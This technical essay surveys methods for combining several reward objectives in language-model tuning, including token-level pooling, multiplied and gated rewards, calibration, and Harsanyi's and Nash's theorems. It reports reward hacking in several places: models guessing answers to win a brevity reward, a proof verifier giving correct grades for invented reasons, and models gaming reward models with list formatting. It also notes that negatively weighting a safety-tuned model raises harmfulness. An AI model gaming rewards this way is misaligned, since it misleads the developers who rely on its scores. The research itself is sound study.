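The right-hand side is the model we would get by tuning on the weighted sum of the rewards. For whole responses, the weighted geometric mean of the tuned models is therefore optimal for any weighted sum of their rewards, with no further training. This way of merging distributions is called logarithmic pooling. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as logarithmic pooling of the reference model with the preferences in the reward.

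Language models write one token at a time, so they can be combined approximately by multiplying their probabilities for the next token, normalising, picking a token and repeating. This approximation ignores how much the models' probabilities will differ on later tokens. Averaging soft Q-functions introduces the same error.

For example, suppose a helpful model and a harmless model both start a response with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Generally" 40% of the time. After "Sure", the helpful model gives detailed steps 99% of the time and the harmless model gives a warning 99% of the time. After "Generally", both give the same overview. The table shows the result of combining the two models with equal weights.

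| Response | Helpful model | Harmless model | Combined token by token | Combined as whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then detailed steps | 59.4% | 0.6% | 30% | 11.5% |
| "Sure", then a warning | 0.6% | 59.4% | 30% | 11.5% |
| "Generally", then an overview | 40% | 40% | 40% | 77% |

The overview is the only response to which both models assign a high probability. The token-by-token method still starts with "Sure" 60% of the time, because the models disagree only after that word.

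In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the token-by-token rule and always take the highest-scoring token. They call this multi-objective decoding and acknowledge that working at the token level may make the responses worse. The user can change the weights at any time but has to keep all the models in memory.

One test used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, multi-objective decoding earned a total reward 12.8% higher than parameter merging, which averages the models' parameters and takes less compute. Retraining on the weighted sum of the rewards balanced harmlessness and humour better than multi-objective decoding did. On a summarising task, multi-objective decoding generally did better than retraining, which shouldn't happen if training reaches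 the optimum.

They also combined three existing models, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general quality. Higher scores in the table are better, except for toxicity.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general) | General reasoning | Maths | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
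| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

The last combination beats the coding model on every test. The comparison slightly favors the combination, since the coding model has 7 billion parameters and the other two have 13 billion. With equal weights, the combination is worse at coding than any of the three models alone. The formula doesn't strictly apply, because models of different sizes can't have started from the same reference model.

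The weights can also be negative as long as they sum to 1. A negative weight negates a goal by division. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model a weight of 5 and a harmless model a weight of −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Someone with access to a model tuned for safety can therefore use it to make another model more dangerous.

Combining the models this way depends on the KL penalty or a similar penalty. Without one, each tuned model puts all its probability on its own favourite response, so the models don't show which other response would be the best compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the compromise from such models. With the penalty, every response that has nonzero probability under π₀ keeps some probability, and the ratios of these probabilities reveal the rewards.

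### From scores to the chance of being good

Multiplying tuned models reproduces the weighted sum of their rewards, so a high score on one property can still offset a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wanted responses that are good on every property, so in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* they changed the rewards before adding them.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses that people have compared. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the sigmoid function. Only differences in reward are meaningful, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

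Wang and colleagues call a response "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen baseline response. The probability that it is good is σ(m), where the margin m is its reward minus the baseline's. They want tuning to reweight responses by this probability raised to a power that sets the strength of the tuning. Fine-tuning multiplies π₀ by the exponential of the reward, so the reward that gives this result is log σ(m). "Good" is then an optimality variable whose likelihood is a sigmoid of the reward instead of an exponential.

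For several properties, they add the transformed rewards:

u = log σ(m₁) + log σ(m₂) + …

This is the log-probability that the response is good on every property, if the judgments are independent given the prompt and the response.

Suppose one response has margins of 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another has margins of 1 for both.

| Margins | Raw sum | Chances of being good | Product |
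|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 3 | 0.98 and 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.53 |

The raw sum is higher for the first response, even though that response is probably worse than the baseline on harmlessness. The product is higher for the second. If the reference model gives both the same probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, tuning on the raw sum makes the first response 2.7 times as likely as the second, while tuning on the transformed sum makes the second twice as likely as the first.

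The transformation also affects tuning when there is only one property to improve. Raising a response's chance of beating the baseline from 99% to 99.9% makes it about 10 times as likely with the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely with the transformed one. Wang and colleagues argue that reward models can't reliably detect such small improvements, so a language model tuned on raw rewards learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

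### Testing helpful and harmless

They tested this on two public datasets of human preferences, one with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and one with 42,000 for harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on one half and used the other half for tuning. They tuned PaLM 2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalties.

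In experiments that tuned for one property at a time, the helpfulness baseline was the 85th percentile of the reference model's responses, estimated from 64 samples per prompt. The harmlessness baseline was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Tuning with the transformed reward gave better results than tuning with the raw one at every distance from the reference model, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model used as a judge. It also led to fewer responses that relied on known tricks, such as formatting everything as a list or telling the user to consult a professional.

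They compared two ways of combining the properties, the transformed sum and the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a win if it beat the reference model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won clearly more often at all levels of tuning, and its two rewards were more often similar to each other. It also won when they did no tuning and picked the best of up to 191 responses from the reference model. That test left little opportunity to exploit the reward models, so the advantage probably came from the logical "and".

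The test favours the transformed sum, because the transformed sum maximises something close to winning on both properties. In the best-of-many test, the baselines were the same medians used to define a win. Someone who would accept a slightly less harmless response for a much more helpful one might prefer the weighted sum's results. The larger reward model that judged the responses was trained on the same human preferences as the small ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

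### Multiplied and gated rewards since 2025

Recent critics of weighted sums mostly object to this kind of compensation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of fine-tuning, objects that a weighted sum rewards good citations even when the answer is wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same weakness in rubrics (checklists of criteria for a response), where a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

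Several large developers now multiply at least some rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. On safety-related prompts, the reward is helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A polite refusal with useful alternatives counts as partly helpful, so the model can get some reward even when it can't safely do what the user asks.

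They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The old version was trained to refuse unsafe requests. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. The reviewers found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one more helpful 30% of the time. These are good results, but they don't show that multiplying rewards works better than adding them, because the old version wasn't trained on a weighted sum.

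OpenAI's method also differs from Wang and colleagues' in using the product itself as the reward, rather than its logarithm. For the two responses above, with products of 0.26 and 0.53, a KL weight of 1 makes the second only 1.3 times as likely as the first, instead of twice as likely. A safety score of zero lowers the reward by at most 1, whereas with the logarithm the reward would be minus infinity.

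*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards by both multiplication and addition. It trains a verifier to grade proofs and explain their flaws. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade for invented reasons. Multiplying its reward by a score for whether the flaws were real raised the average quality of its explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the same model that supplied the score in training, without making its grades less accurate. The reward for the model that writes proofs is a score for correct formatting multiplied by a weighted sum, with 76% of the weight on the proof and 24% on the model's assessment of its own work.

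A gate of this kind makes one reward a condition for earning the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a response no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise uses a weighted sum. *H²R* (2026) compares gates on maths problems where a model can earn extra reward for its reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% when only correct answers could earn the extra reward, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate.

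Researchers have found a similar pattern when they reward short answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) multiply the task reward by a factor that falls as the response gets longer. On a set of competition problems, their model scored 44.0% with an average of 8,760 tokens. A model trained without length control scored 41.0% with an average of 12,885 tokens. When they added a length term instead, the model quickly shortened its answers and did worse at the task at every weight they tried.

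Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They gave one reward for solving a maths problem and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
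| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With every reward except the first and last, the model learned to guess an answer without working it out. The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and short. The untrained model almost never produced one, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to get any reward. The gated reward gives half credit for a correct long answer and full credit for a correct short one. This lets the model learn to solve the problem first and shorten its answer later, so it ended up producing more correct, short answers than it did with the minimum, which rewards nothing else.

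If rewards are always 0 or 1, their product equals their minimum, so a plain product would also have failed here. The gate works because its second factor is never less than one half.

A small weight on brevity doesn't solve the problem because the training method rescales rewards. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If every response in the group is wrong, short ones get a reward of 0.1 and long ones get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1, so brevity has as much influence as it would with a weight of 1.

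*GDPO* (2026) points out that GRPO can also give the same training signal to different combinations of rewards. To address this, it standardises each reward separately before adding them. In the brevity test, a similar method solved only 21.7% of problems. Separate standardisation can also weaken a gate. *CONCUR* (2026) shows that a gated reward can still conflict with the main one after standardisation, and adjusts the standardised scores to prevent this.

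These experiments are strong evidence against adding an easy reward to a hard one. They are less informative about combining two equally important goals, because a gate requires someone to decide which goal comes first. *Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes choosing the reward that changes the model least in a short trial run, but acknowledges that its method doesn't handle several primary goals.

Other researchers treat the goals symmetrically. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of averages, (Σ wᵢ rᵢ^p)^(1/p), for positive rewards. The average equals the weighted sum when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0, and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to design molecules, using the geometric mean as a smooth substitute for the minimum. When p is below 1, multiplying separately tuned models no longer gives the correct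 model for the combined reward, because their product corresponds to a weighted sum.

### Calibration and the choice of baseline

A product of probabilities is only meaningful if the reward models are calibrated. For example, if a reward model gives each of a set of responses a 70% chance of beating the baseline, people should prefer about 70% of them to the baseline.

Suppose response X has a 70% chance of being good on each of two properties, while response Y has a 50% chance on the first and a 90% chance on the second. The products are 0.49 and 0.45, so X ranks higher. If the first reward model's margins are half as large as they should be, its 70% becomes 60% and its 50% stays the same. The products are then 0.42 and 0.45, so Y ranks higher because of a scaling error. A weighted sum is also sensitive to scale, but the developer can correct for that by adjusting the weight.

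Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their judgments are almost yes-or-no answers.

One way to remove differences in scale between reward models is to replace each score with its rank. *InfAlign* (2024) scores a response by the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that receive a lower reward. This share depends only on how the reward model orders the responses. Ranking doesn't correct a wrong order, and it discards information about how much better one response is than another.

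The baseline is harder to deal with because it partly determines the composite goal. We can see this by moving the baselines in the earlier example.

| Baselines | First response | Second response | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Margins 4, −1; product 0.26 | Margins 1, 1; product 0.53 | Second |
| Harmlessness baseline 3 lower | Margins 4, 2; product 0.86 | Margins 1, 4; product 0.72 | First |
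| Both baselines 5 higher | Margins −1, −6; product 0.0007 | Margins −4, −4; product 0.0003 | First |

In the second row, both responses are well within the lower standard for harmlessness, so their ranking depends on helpfulness. In the third, neither response is close to good enough. For large negative margins, log σ(m) is almost equal to m, so the transformed sum behaves like the raw sum, and a gain in one reward can again offset a loss in another.

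Wang and colleagues regard this as a useful control, and adjust the baselines instead of weighting the properties. In their tests, a baseline of zero for every prompt did worse than leaving the reward untransformed. They recommend a baseline that the model can realistically reach, such as a high percentile of the rewards for its own responses.

We can also avoid relying on a single baseline. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) averages σ(m) over several baseline responses, which gives the probability of beating one chosen at random. The estimate still depends on the sample. With 64 responses, the estimate of a true rank of 85% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that if the same sample is reused throughout training, this error stays fixed and doesn't average out. For the transformations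 it studies, errors matter most for the highest-ranked responses.

### When one factor is close to zero

When safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, raising helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8 adds only 0.006 to the reward of a response with a safety score of 0.01, so the model learns little about helpfulness until it is safe. With yes-or-no scores, it may learn nothing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that all eight responses scored zero in 18% of groups, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. This happens more often as criteria are added. If each response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, the chance that none of the eight meets every criterion is 0.4% with one criterion and 78% with five.

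Taking the logarithm of the product fixes the problem for scores that are small but not zero. The same improvement in helpfulness then adds log 4, or about 1.4, however unsafe the response is. But the model then learns to prefer a helpful unsafe response to an unhelpful unsafe one, which is the opposite of what a safety team wants, so the plain product's weak signal is an advantage here.

The sigmoid can also flatten differences between scores before they are multiplied. *SHIFT* (2026), which tunes video generators, found that sigmoid rewards near 0 or 1 effectively stalled training, and used the raw scores instead. The log-sigmoid avoids this problem for poor responses but still flattens differences between very good ones. For yes-or-no rewards, the practical solution is to give partial credit, as in the gated reward for brevity.

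### Properties that overlap

If two reward models partly measure the same thing, both sums and products count it twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, estimated how much this matters when training a model to use software tools. Correlations between rewards accounted for 34% of the variation in a weighted sum of equally standardised rewards when there were two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. The rewards were correlated partly because a gate set the other rewards to zero whenever the answer was wrong.

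Whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If a developer values accuracy at 1 and formatting at 0.3, the sum is fine, even if accurate answers are usually well formatted. But if the 0.3 is supposed to apply only to what formatting adds beyond accuracy, the sum gives formatting too much influence.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for the second case by removing the correlations between the rewards before adding them. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this correction gives the second reward a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths test where the two rewards were nearly identical, the model learned to format its answers badly, and its formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With three or four rewards for tool use, the correction raised the training reward by almost 4%, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower.

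Using a product wrongly assumes that the judgments are independent, and as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, separate reward models can't show how the judgments are related. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) tries to supply this missing information for rubrics. It builds a graph of which criteria depend on which, adjusts each score based on the related scores, and takes a weighted sum of the results. This can stop a response from earning credit for a detail when it has failed the requirement that the detail depends on, but only if the graph is right.

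## Whether these operations go beyond weighted sums of utilities

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so it isn't obvious how much multiplying reward scores differs from adding them, although developers who multiply scores usually present it as an alternative.

All of these operations fit within expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The theory requires only that an agent assign each outcome a number, its utility, and prefer the option with the highest average utility. Any function of two likelihoods, p₁ and p₂, assigns each outcome a number, so an agent that maximises the average of their product, mixture or minimum is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

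Whether the composite utility is a weighted sum of the component utilities depends on what the component utilities are. If they are log p₁ and log p₂, multiplying the likelihoods adds the utilities, while mixing the likelihoods combines the utilities nonlinearly. If they are p₁ and p₂, mixing adds the utilities and multiplying combines them nonlinearly.

### Gambles decide between p and log p

We need gambles to tell whether p or log p is the right utility, because both rank sure outcomes in the same order. In the delivery robot example, corridor A has likelihoods of 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety, B has the reverse, and C has 0.4 for both. The robot could also toss a coin and take A on heads and B on tails. Under the speed goal alone, the coin toss has an average p of 0.5, which is better than C's 0.4, but its average log p is −1.20, which is worse than C's −0.92.

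Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain the general point, which goes back to Amartya Sen, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. If someone's preferences among gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility U whose average ranks the gambles correctly. We can also represent these preferences by exp(U) or U³, since both increase whenever U does, but we can't then rank gambles by the average of exp(U) or U³. Ranking by the average works only for U and for rescaled or shifted versions of it. So p and log p can't both be utilities in this sense for the same agent.

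In standard reinforcement learning, the agent maximises expected reward. Its utility is therefore log p, which equals the reward divided by the temperature, up to a constant. An agent that conditions exactly on optimality in a random world ranks gambles by average p instead, which is why it preferred a one-in-ten chance of 0 to a sure −3. Levine's correction holds the dynamics at their true probabilities, which changes the utility from p to log p.

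If p is a real chance of success, log p is hard to defend. Suppose p₁ is the robot's chance of arriving on time. The flip gives it a 50% chance overall and C gives it 40%, so anyone who only wants the robot to arrive on time should prefer the flip. This problem affects the language-model rewards of Wang and colleagues, who treat p as the chance that people would prefer a response to a baseline. Apart from the KL penalty, their objective favours a model whose responses all have a 40% chance of being preferred over one that alternates between 90% and 10%.

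### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Reading p as a utility fits the target-based models of decision analysts. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) explains why such models work. If a bounded, continuous utility increases with the size of a prize and we rescale it to run from 0 to 1, it has the same form as the cumulative distribution function of a random target. The expected utility of a gamble is then its chance of meeting the target, provided the gamble and the target are independent. The target might be an uncertain minimum requirement, or what the person could get by declining the gamble. Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that they find none of their interpretations completely convincing.

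The optimality likelihood fits this pattern when the target is the maximum reward minus a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The probability that a reward r meets the target is then exp((r − max r)/τ).

This target is demanding, since its most likely values are just below the best reward available. Castagnoli and Li Calzi trace risk aversion to a pessimistic benchmark, for which bad outcomes are the most likely. The demanding target here instead makes an agent that maximises average p take risks with its reward, and the risks grow as the temperature falls.

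*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* applies the product and "at least one" rules to groups whose members have independent targets. Both rules change the group's attitude to risk. If each member has the utility 1 − exp(−λᵢx), the "at least one" rule adds up the λᵢ, so the group is more risk-averse than any member. Multiplying optimality likelihoods has the opposite effect. Two goals with the same reward r have a product proportional to exp(2r/τ), and maximising its average leads to more risk-taking than pursuing either goal alone.

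### One formula for mixture, product and "at least one"

If p is the utility, decision analysts have a formula that covers most of the operations. Keeney (1974), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, derives it for groups:

1 + ku = Π (1 + k kᵢ uᵢ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the composite utility of meeting goal i fully and the others not at all, and k is whatever makes u equal 1 when every uᵢ is 1. When k = 0, the formula reduces to a weighted sum.

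For two equally important goals, with k₁ = k₂ = c, it becomes

u = c(u₁ + u₂) + (1 − 2c)u₁u₂

| Value of meeting only one goal, c | k | Operation | A or B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches 0 | Grows without limit | Product | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 15 | Between product and mixture | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | At least one | 0.91 | 0.64 |

We can therefore choose an operation by deciding how much it is worth to meet one goal fully and fail completely at the other, if meeting both is worth 1. Corridor C is best if this value is below about 0.21, and A and B are best if it is higher. The value need not be 0, 0.5 or 1, so we have no particular reason to use only the operations with familiar names.

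Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives conditions under which someone's preferences have this form. With two attributes, the main requirement is that preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the level of the other. Keeney used the method to model the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to balance shortages against expired blood. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* describes a six-attribute application to the development of Mexico City's airport.

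The formula requires utilities with limits. According to *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, if utility has no upper or lower limit, only the additive form avoids reversing some preferences. In the two-goal version, for example, raising u₁ by one unit changes u by c + (1 − 2c)u₂. With c = 0.2, this change is negative whenever u₂ is below −1/3, so doing better at the first goal lowers the total. Rewards, unlike likelihoods, can be negative, so multiplying rewards of −1 and −1 gives the same score as multiplying 1 and 1.

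### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for weighted sums comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). The paper describes a group of people and an observer who ranks options on the group's behalf. We can replace the people with component goals and the observer with the composite goal.

The theorem assumes that the component goals and the composite goal all rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto condition. If one option is at least as good as another under every component goal, it must be at least as good under the composite goal. If it is also better under some component goal, it must be better under the composite. The composite utility is then a weighted sum of the component utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant.

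Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with 50–50 gambles. Let W(u₁, u₂) be the composite utility, with W(0, 0) = 0, and compare two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | (u₁, u₂) | (0, 0) |
| Apart | (u₁, 0) | (0, u₂) |

The expected utilities are u₁/2 and u₂/2 in both gambles, so by the Pareto condition the composite goal must rank them equally. This gives

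W(u₁, u₂) = W(u₁, 0) + W(0, u₂)

Under the first goal, a sure utility of u₁ is as good as a gamble that gives 1 with probability u₁ and 0 otherwise. Both options have utility 0 under the second goal, so the Pareto condition again implies that W(u₁, 0) = u₁W(1, 0). Similarly, W(0, u₂) = u₂W(0, 1), so W is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. This proof assumes that every combination of outcomes is possible, but harder proofs don't need that assumption.

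Mongin and Pivato also describe a weaker version, which only requires the composite goal to be indifferent when every component goal is. This allows negative weights, which can represent negation. Flipping the sign of a reward gives log p a weight of −1, and taking 1 − p gives p a weight of −1.

The theorem matters because rules other than weighted sums can choose an option that is worse for every component goal. The coin flip example shows that both multiplying and mixing can do this.

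| Utility | Flip, for each goal | C, for each goal | Better for both goals | Product's choice | Mixture's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.4 | Flip | C | Flip |
| log p | −1.20 | −0.92 | C | C | Flip |

A and B tie under both operations, so the flip scores the same as either of them. It therefore loses to C under the product and beats C under the mixture. An agent that multiplies likelihoods turns down the flip, which is better for both goals if p is the utility, and an agent that mixes them turns down C, which is better for both goals if log p is the utility.

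*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to a hypothetical AI that acts on everyone's combined preferences. It argues that readers who dislike adding up utilities should accept it, because any other rule could lead the AI to make a choice that is bad for everyone.

Keeney derives the weighted sum from a similar assumption but objects that it treats the "balance" of utilities as unimportant. If u₁ and u₂ are both 1 in the two gambles above, "together" meets both goals or neither, while "apart" always meets exactly one. A weighted sum gives both gambles the same score, whereas the product scores them at 0.5 and 0, respectively, and the "at least one" rule scores them at 0.5 and 1.

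This is a reasonable complaint if the robot is delivering a lock and its key, since each is useless without the other. But in that case it's odd to say there are two goals, each with its own value. The Pareto condition is only plausible if the component goals cover everything we care about, and here they leave out the value of having both.

One can also accept the theorem and still favor compromise, as multiplying does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that utility need not be proportional to well-being. If each extra unit of well-being adds less utility than the last, adding up utilities gives priority to people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Similarly, p might measure how well the robot serves a goal, with log p as the utility. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.69 to the utility, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

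On this reading, multiplying likelihoods is a weighted sum that favours the neglected goal. But the same curve also determines attitudes to risk, so each goal on its own must rank C above the flip. As we saw, that makes little sense if p is a real chance of success.

### Objections to the Pareto condition

Some philosophers and economists accept the Pareto condition for sure outcomes but reject it for gambles. If p is the utility, the coin flip looks better than C under both goals before the robot tosses the coin. After the toss, the robot is in A or B, and one of its goals has a likelihood of 0.1. If the product correctly ranks final outcomes, we know in advance that either result will be worse than C. On this view, it matters little that the flip looks better under both goals beforehand, because either result will be worse than C under one of them.

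In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends an approach of this kind. It replaces each outcome with its "equal-equivalent", the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value. If we rank final outcomes by the product, the equal-equivalent is the square root of p₁p₂. It is 0.3 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so C still beats the flip.

But it matters whether we average the product or its square root. Suppose two goals always have the same likelihood, so they never conflict, and we compare a sure 0.6 with a coin toss between 1 and 0. The sure option is better for both goals, by 0.6 to 0.5. Averaging the product ranks the coin toss higher, by 0.5 to 0.36. Averaging the equal-equivalent, which is the square root of the product, gives 0.6 for the sure option and 0.5 for the coin toss, the same ranking as both goals. So even someone who rejects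 the Pareto condition when goals conflict has a reason to average the square root instead of the product. OpenAI's reward of helpfulness times safety has this flaw. It gives an average score of 0.5 to a model that alternates between perfect and worthless responses, but only 0.36 to one whose responses all score 0.6 on both properties.

The Pareto condition is also doubtful when the component goals come with different predictions. Suppose the goals are speed and safety, and an outdoor route is fast but crowded when it's dry and slow but empty when it rains, so it always meets exactly one goal. The speed goal's model gives an 80% chance of dry weather, and the safety goal's model gives an 80% chance of rain. The outdoor route therefore scores 0.8 under each model, above an indoor route that is sure to score 0.7 on each goal. But whatever the weather, the outdoor route's likelihoods for the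 two goals add up to 1, while the indoor route's add up to 1.4.

Mongin (2017) calls this sort of agreement spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato describe a theorem about two people who have different utilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way. If they and the observer all maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the observer can satisfy the Pareto condition only if the two people have identical probabilities. A robot that combines separately trained value functions could have the same problem, since each function may contain its own errors about the results of the robot's actions.

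### What Nash bargaining supports

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's other assumption, that the observer maximises expected utility. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. An expected utility maximiser has to be indifferent between the two methods, because it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney. In the same way, an agent that ranks A and B equally can't rank a coin toss between them higher.

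It can if it averages first and multiplies afterwards.

| Rule | A | C | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihoods, then average | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average the likelihoods, then multiply | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The rule in the bottom row comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Two parties have to agree on an option, and if they fail, each gets the utility of a fixed "disagreement point". Nash wanted a solution that no alternative could improve for both parties and that treats them alike when their positions are alike. It also shouldn't change when we remove an option that nobody chose, or when we change the units or zero point of either party's utility. The only rule that meets all these requirements is to maximise the product of the parties' expected gains over the disagreement point. With p as the utility and a disagreement point of zero, this rule picks the flip.

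Nash's rule is attractive because it doesn't require us to compare the two utility scales. A weighted sum does, since someone has to judge how much it matters to raise one person's utility from 0 to 1 compared with another's. Keeney calls this comparison the heart of the issue. Nash's rule requires a disagreement point instead. Two companies have one because they can walk away from the deal, but it is much less clear what it should be for a robot's speed and safety goals.

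This argument supports multiplying expected utilities, but most methods for combining likelihoods multiply them outcome by outcome. If log p is the utility, Nash's rule multiplies gains in expected reward, not likelihoods.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) discusses a related family of theorems, in which the composite value is a sum of m(Vᵢ) for some increasing function m. Pitis explains that these theorems are compatible with Harsanyi's, though they look more permissive, because if m isn't linear, the component and composite values can't all be utilities whose expected values rank gambles correctly.

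Averaging first also makes the agent inconsistent over time. Suppose the coin comes up heads and the robot can still change its choice. Corridor A scores 0.09 and C scores 0.16, so the robot switches to C. It would do the same after tails, so it always ends up in C, although it preferred the flip beforehand. To get the benefit of the flip, it has to remember the toss and stick to the result.

### Two opinions about one goal

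Sometimes p₁ and p₂ are two opinions about the same goal. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* gives the example of a university department whose members all want it to rank in the national top five but disagree about how many publications this will take. Each member's "utility" for a result is then an estimate of the chance that it meets the shared target. If each member is instead trying to advance their own reputation, the same notation describes a conflict of interests.

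Statisticians have two standard ways to combine opinions. The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities, like a mixture. We used the logarithmic pool earlier to combine separately tuned language models. In the table, two forecasts of a corridor's state get equal weight.

| | Clear | Crowded | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second forecast | 50% | 49% | 1% |
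| Linear pool | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Logarithmic pool | 56% | 39% | 6% |

Both forecasts give a clear corridor a 50% chance, but the logarithmic pool gives it 56%, because the forecasts disagree about the other two possibilities. Both forecasters would be indifferent between a bet on "clear" and the same bet on a fair coin, but an agent that uses the logarithmic pool would prefer the bet on "clear", which violates the Pareto condition. Mongin and Pivato show that the case for the linear pool parallels Harsanyi's theorem. The same argument supports averaging people's utilities when they share probabilities, and averaging their probabilities when they share utilities.

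The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool because it gives the same result whether we update the forecasts before or after pooling them. Suppose two forecasts give a 90% and a 50% chance that the corridor is clear, and we then hear a noise that is three times as likely if the corridor isn't clear. The updated forecasts are 75% and 25%, and their logarithmic pool is 50%. If we pool first, we get 75%, which the noise also lowers to 50%. With the linear pool, updating first gives 50% and pooling first gives 44%.

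We can fix the linear pool by also shifting weight towards the forecaster who thought the noise more likely. The mixture that flips one coin for the whole trajectory does something similar, since it shifts weight towards the goal that the trajectory has served better so far. A linear pool with changing weights therefore seems the natural choice when we don't know which of two goals is right.

### What a reward at each step can express

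Most reinforcement learning agents receive a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action. This restricts the composite goals we can give them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) count a goal as expressible if some per-step reward ranks every policy correctly. Requiring the reward to pick out only the best policy would be too weak a test, since any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. It would also be of little use in complex environments, where agents rarely find the best policy.

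Suppose the composite goal ranks policies by some function of their expected returns under the component rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a per-step reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the component rewards does. They describe the result as a version of Harsanyi's theorem that allows infinitely many trajectories and is restricted to the gambles that the agent's policies can produce. Except in degenerate cases, no per-step reward can therefore express the aim of maximising the smaller of two expected returns, giving one goal strict priority over another, maximising one return once another has passed a threshold, or maximising Nash's product.

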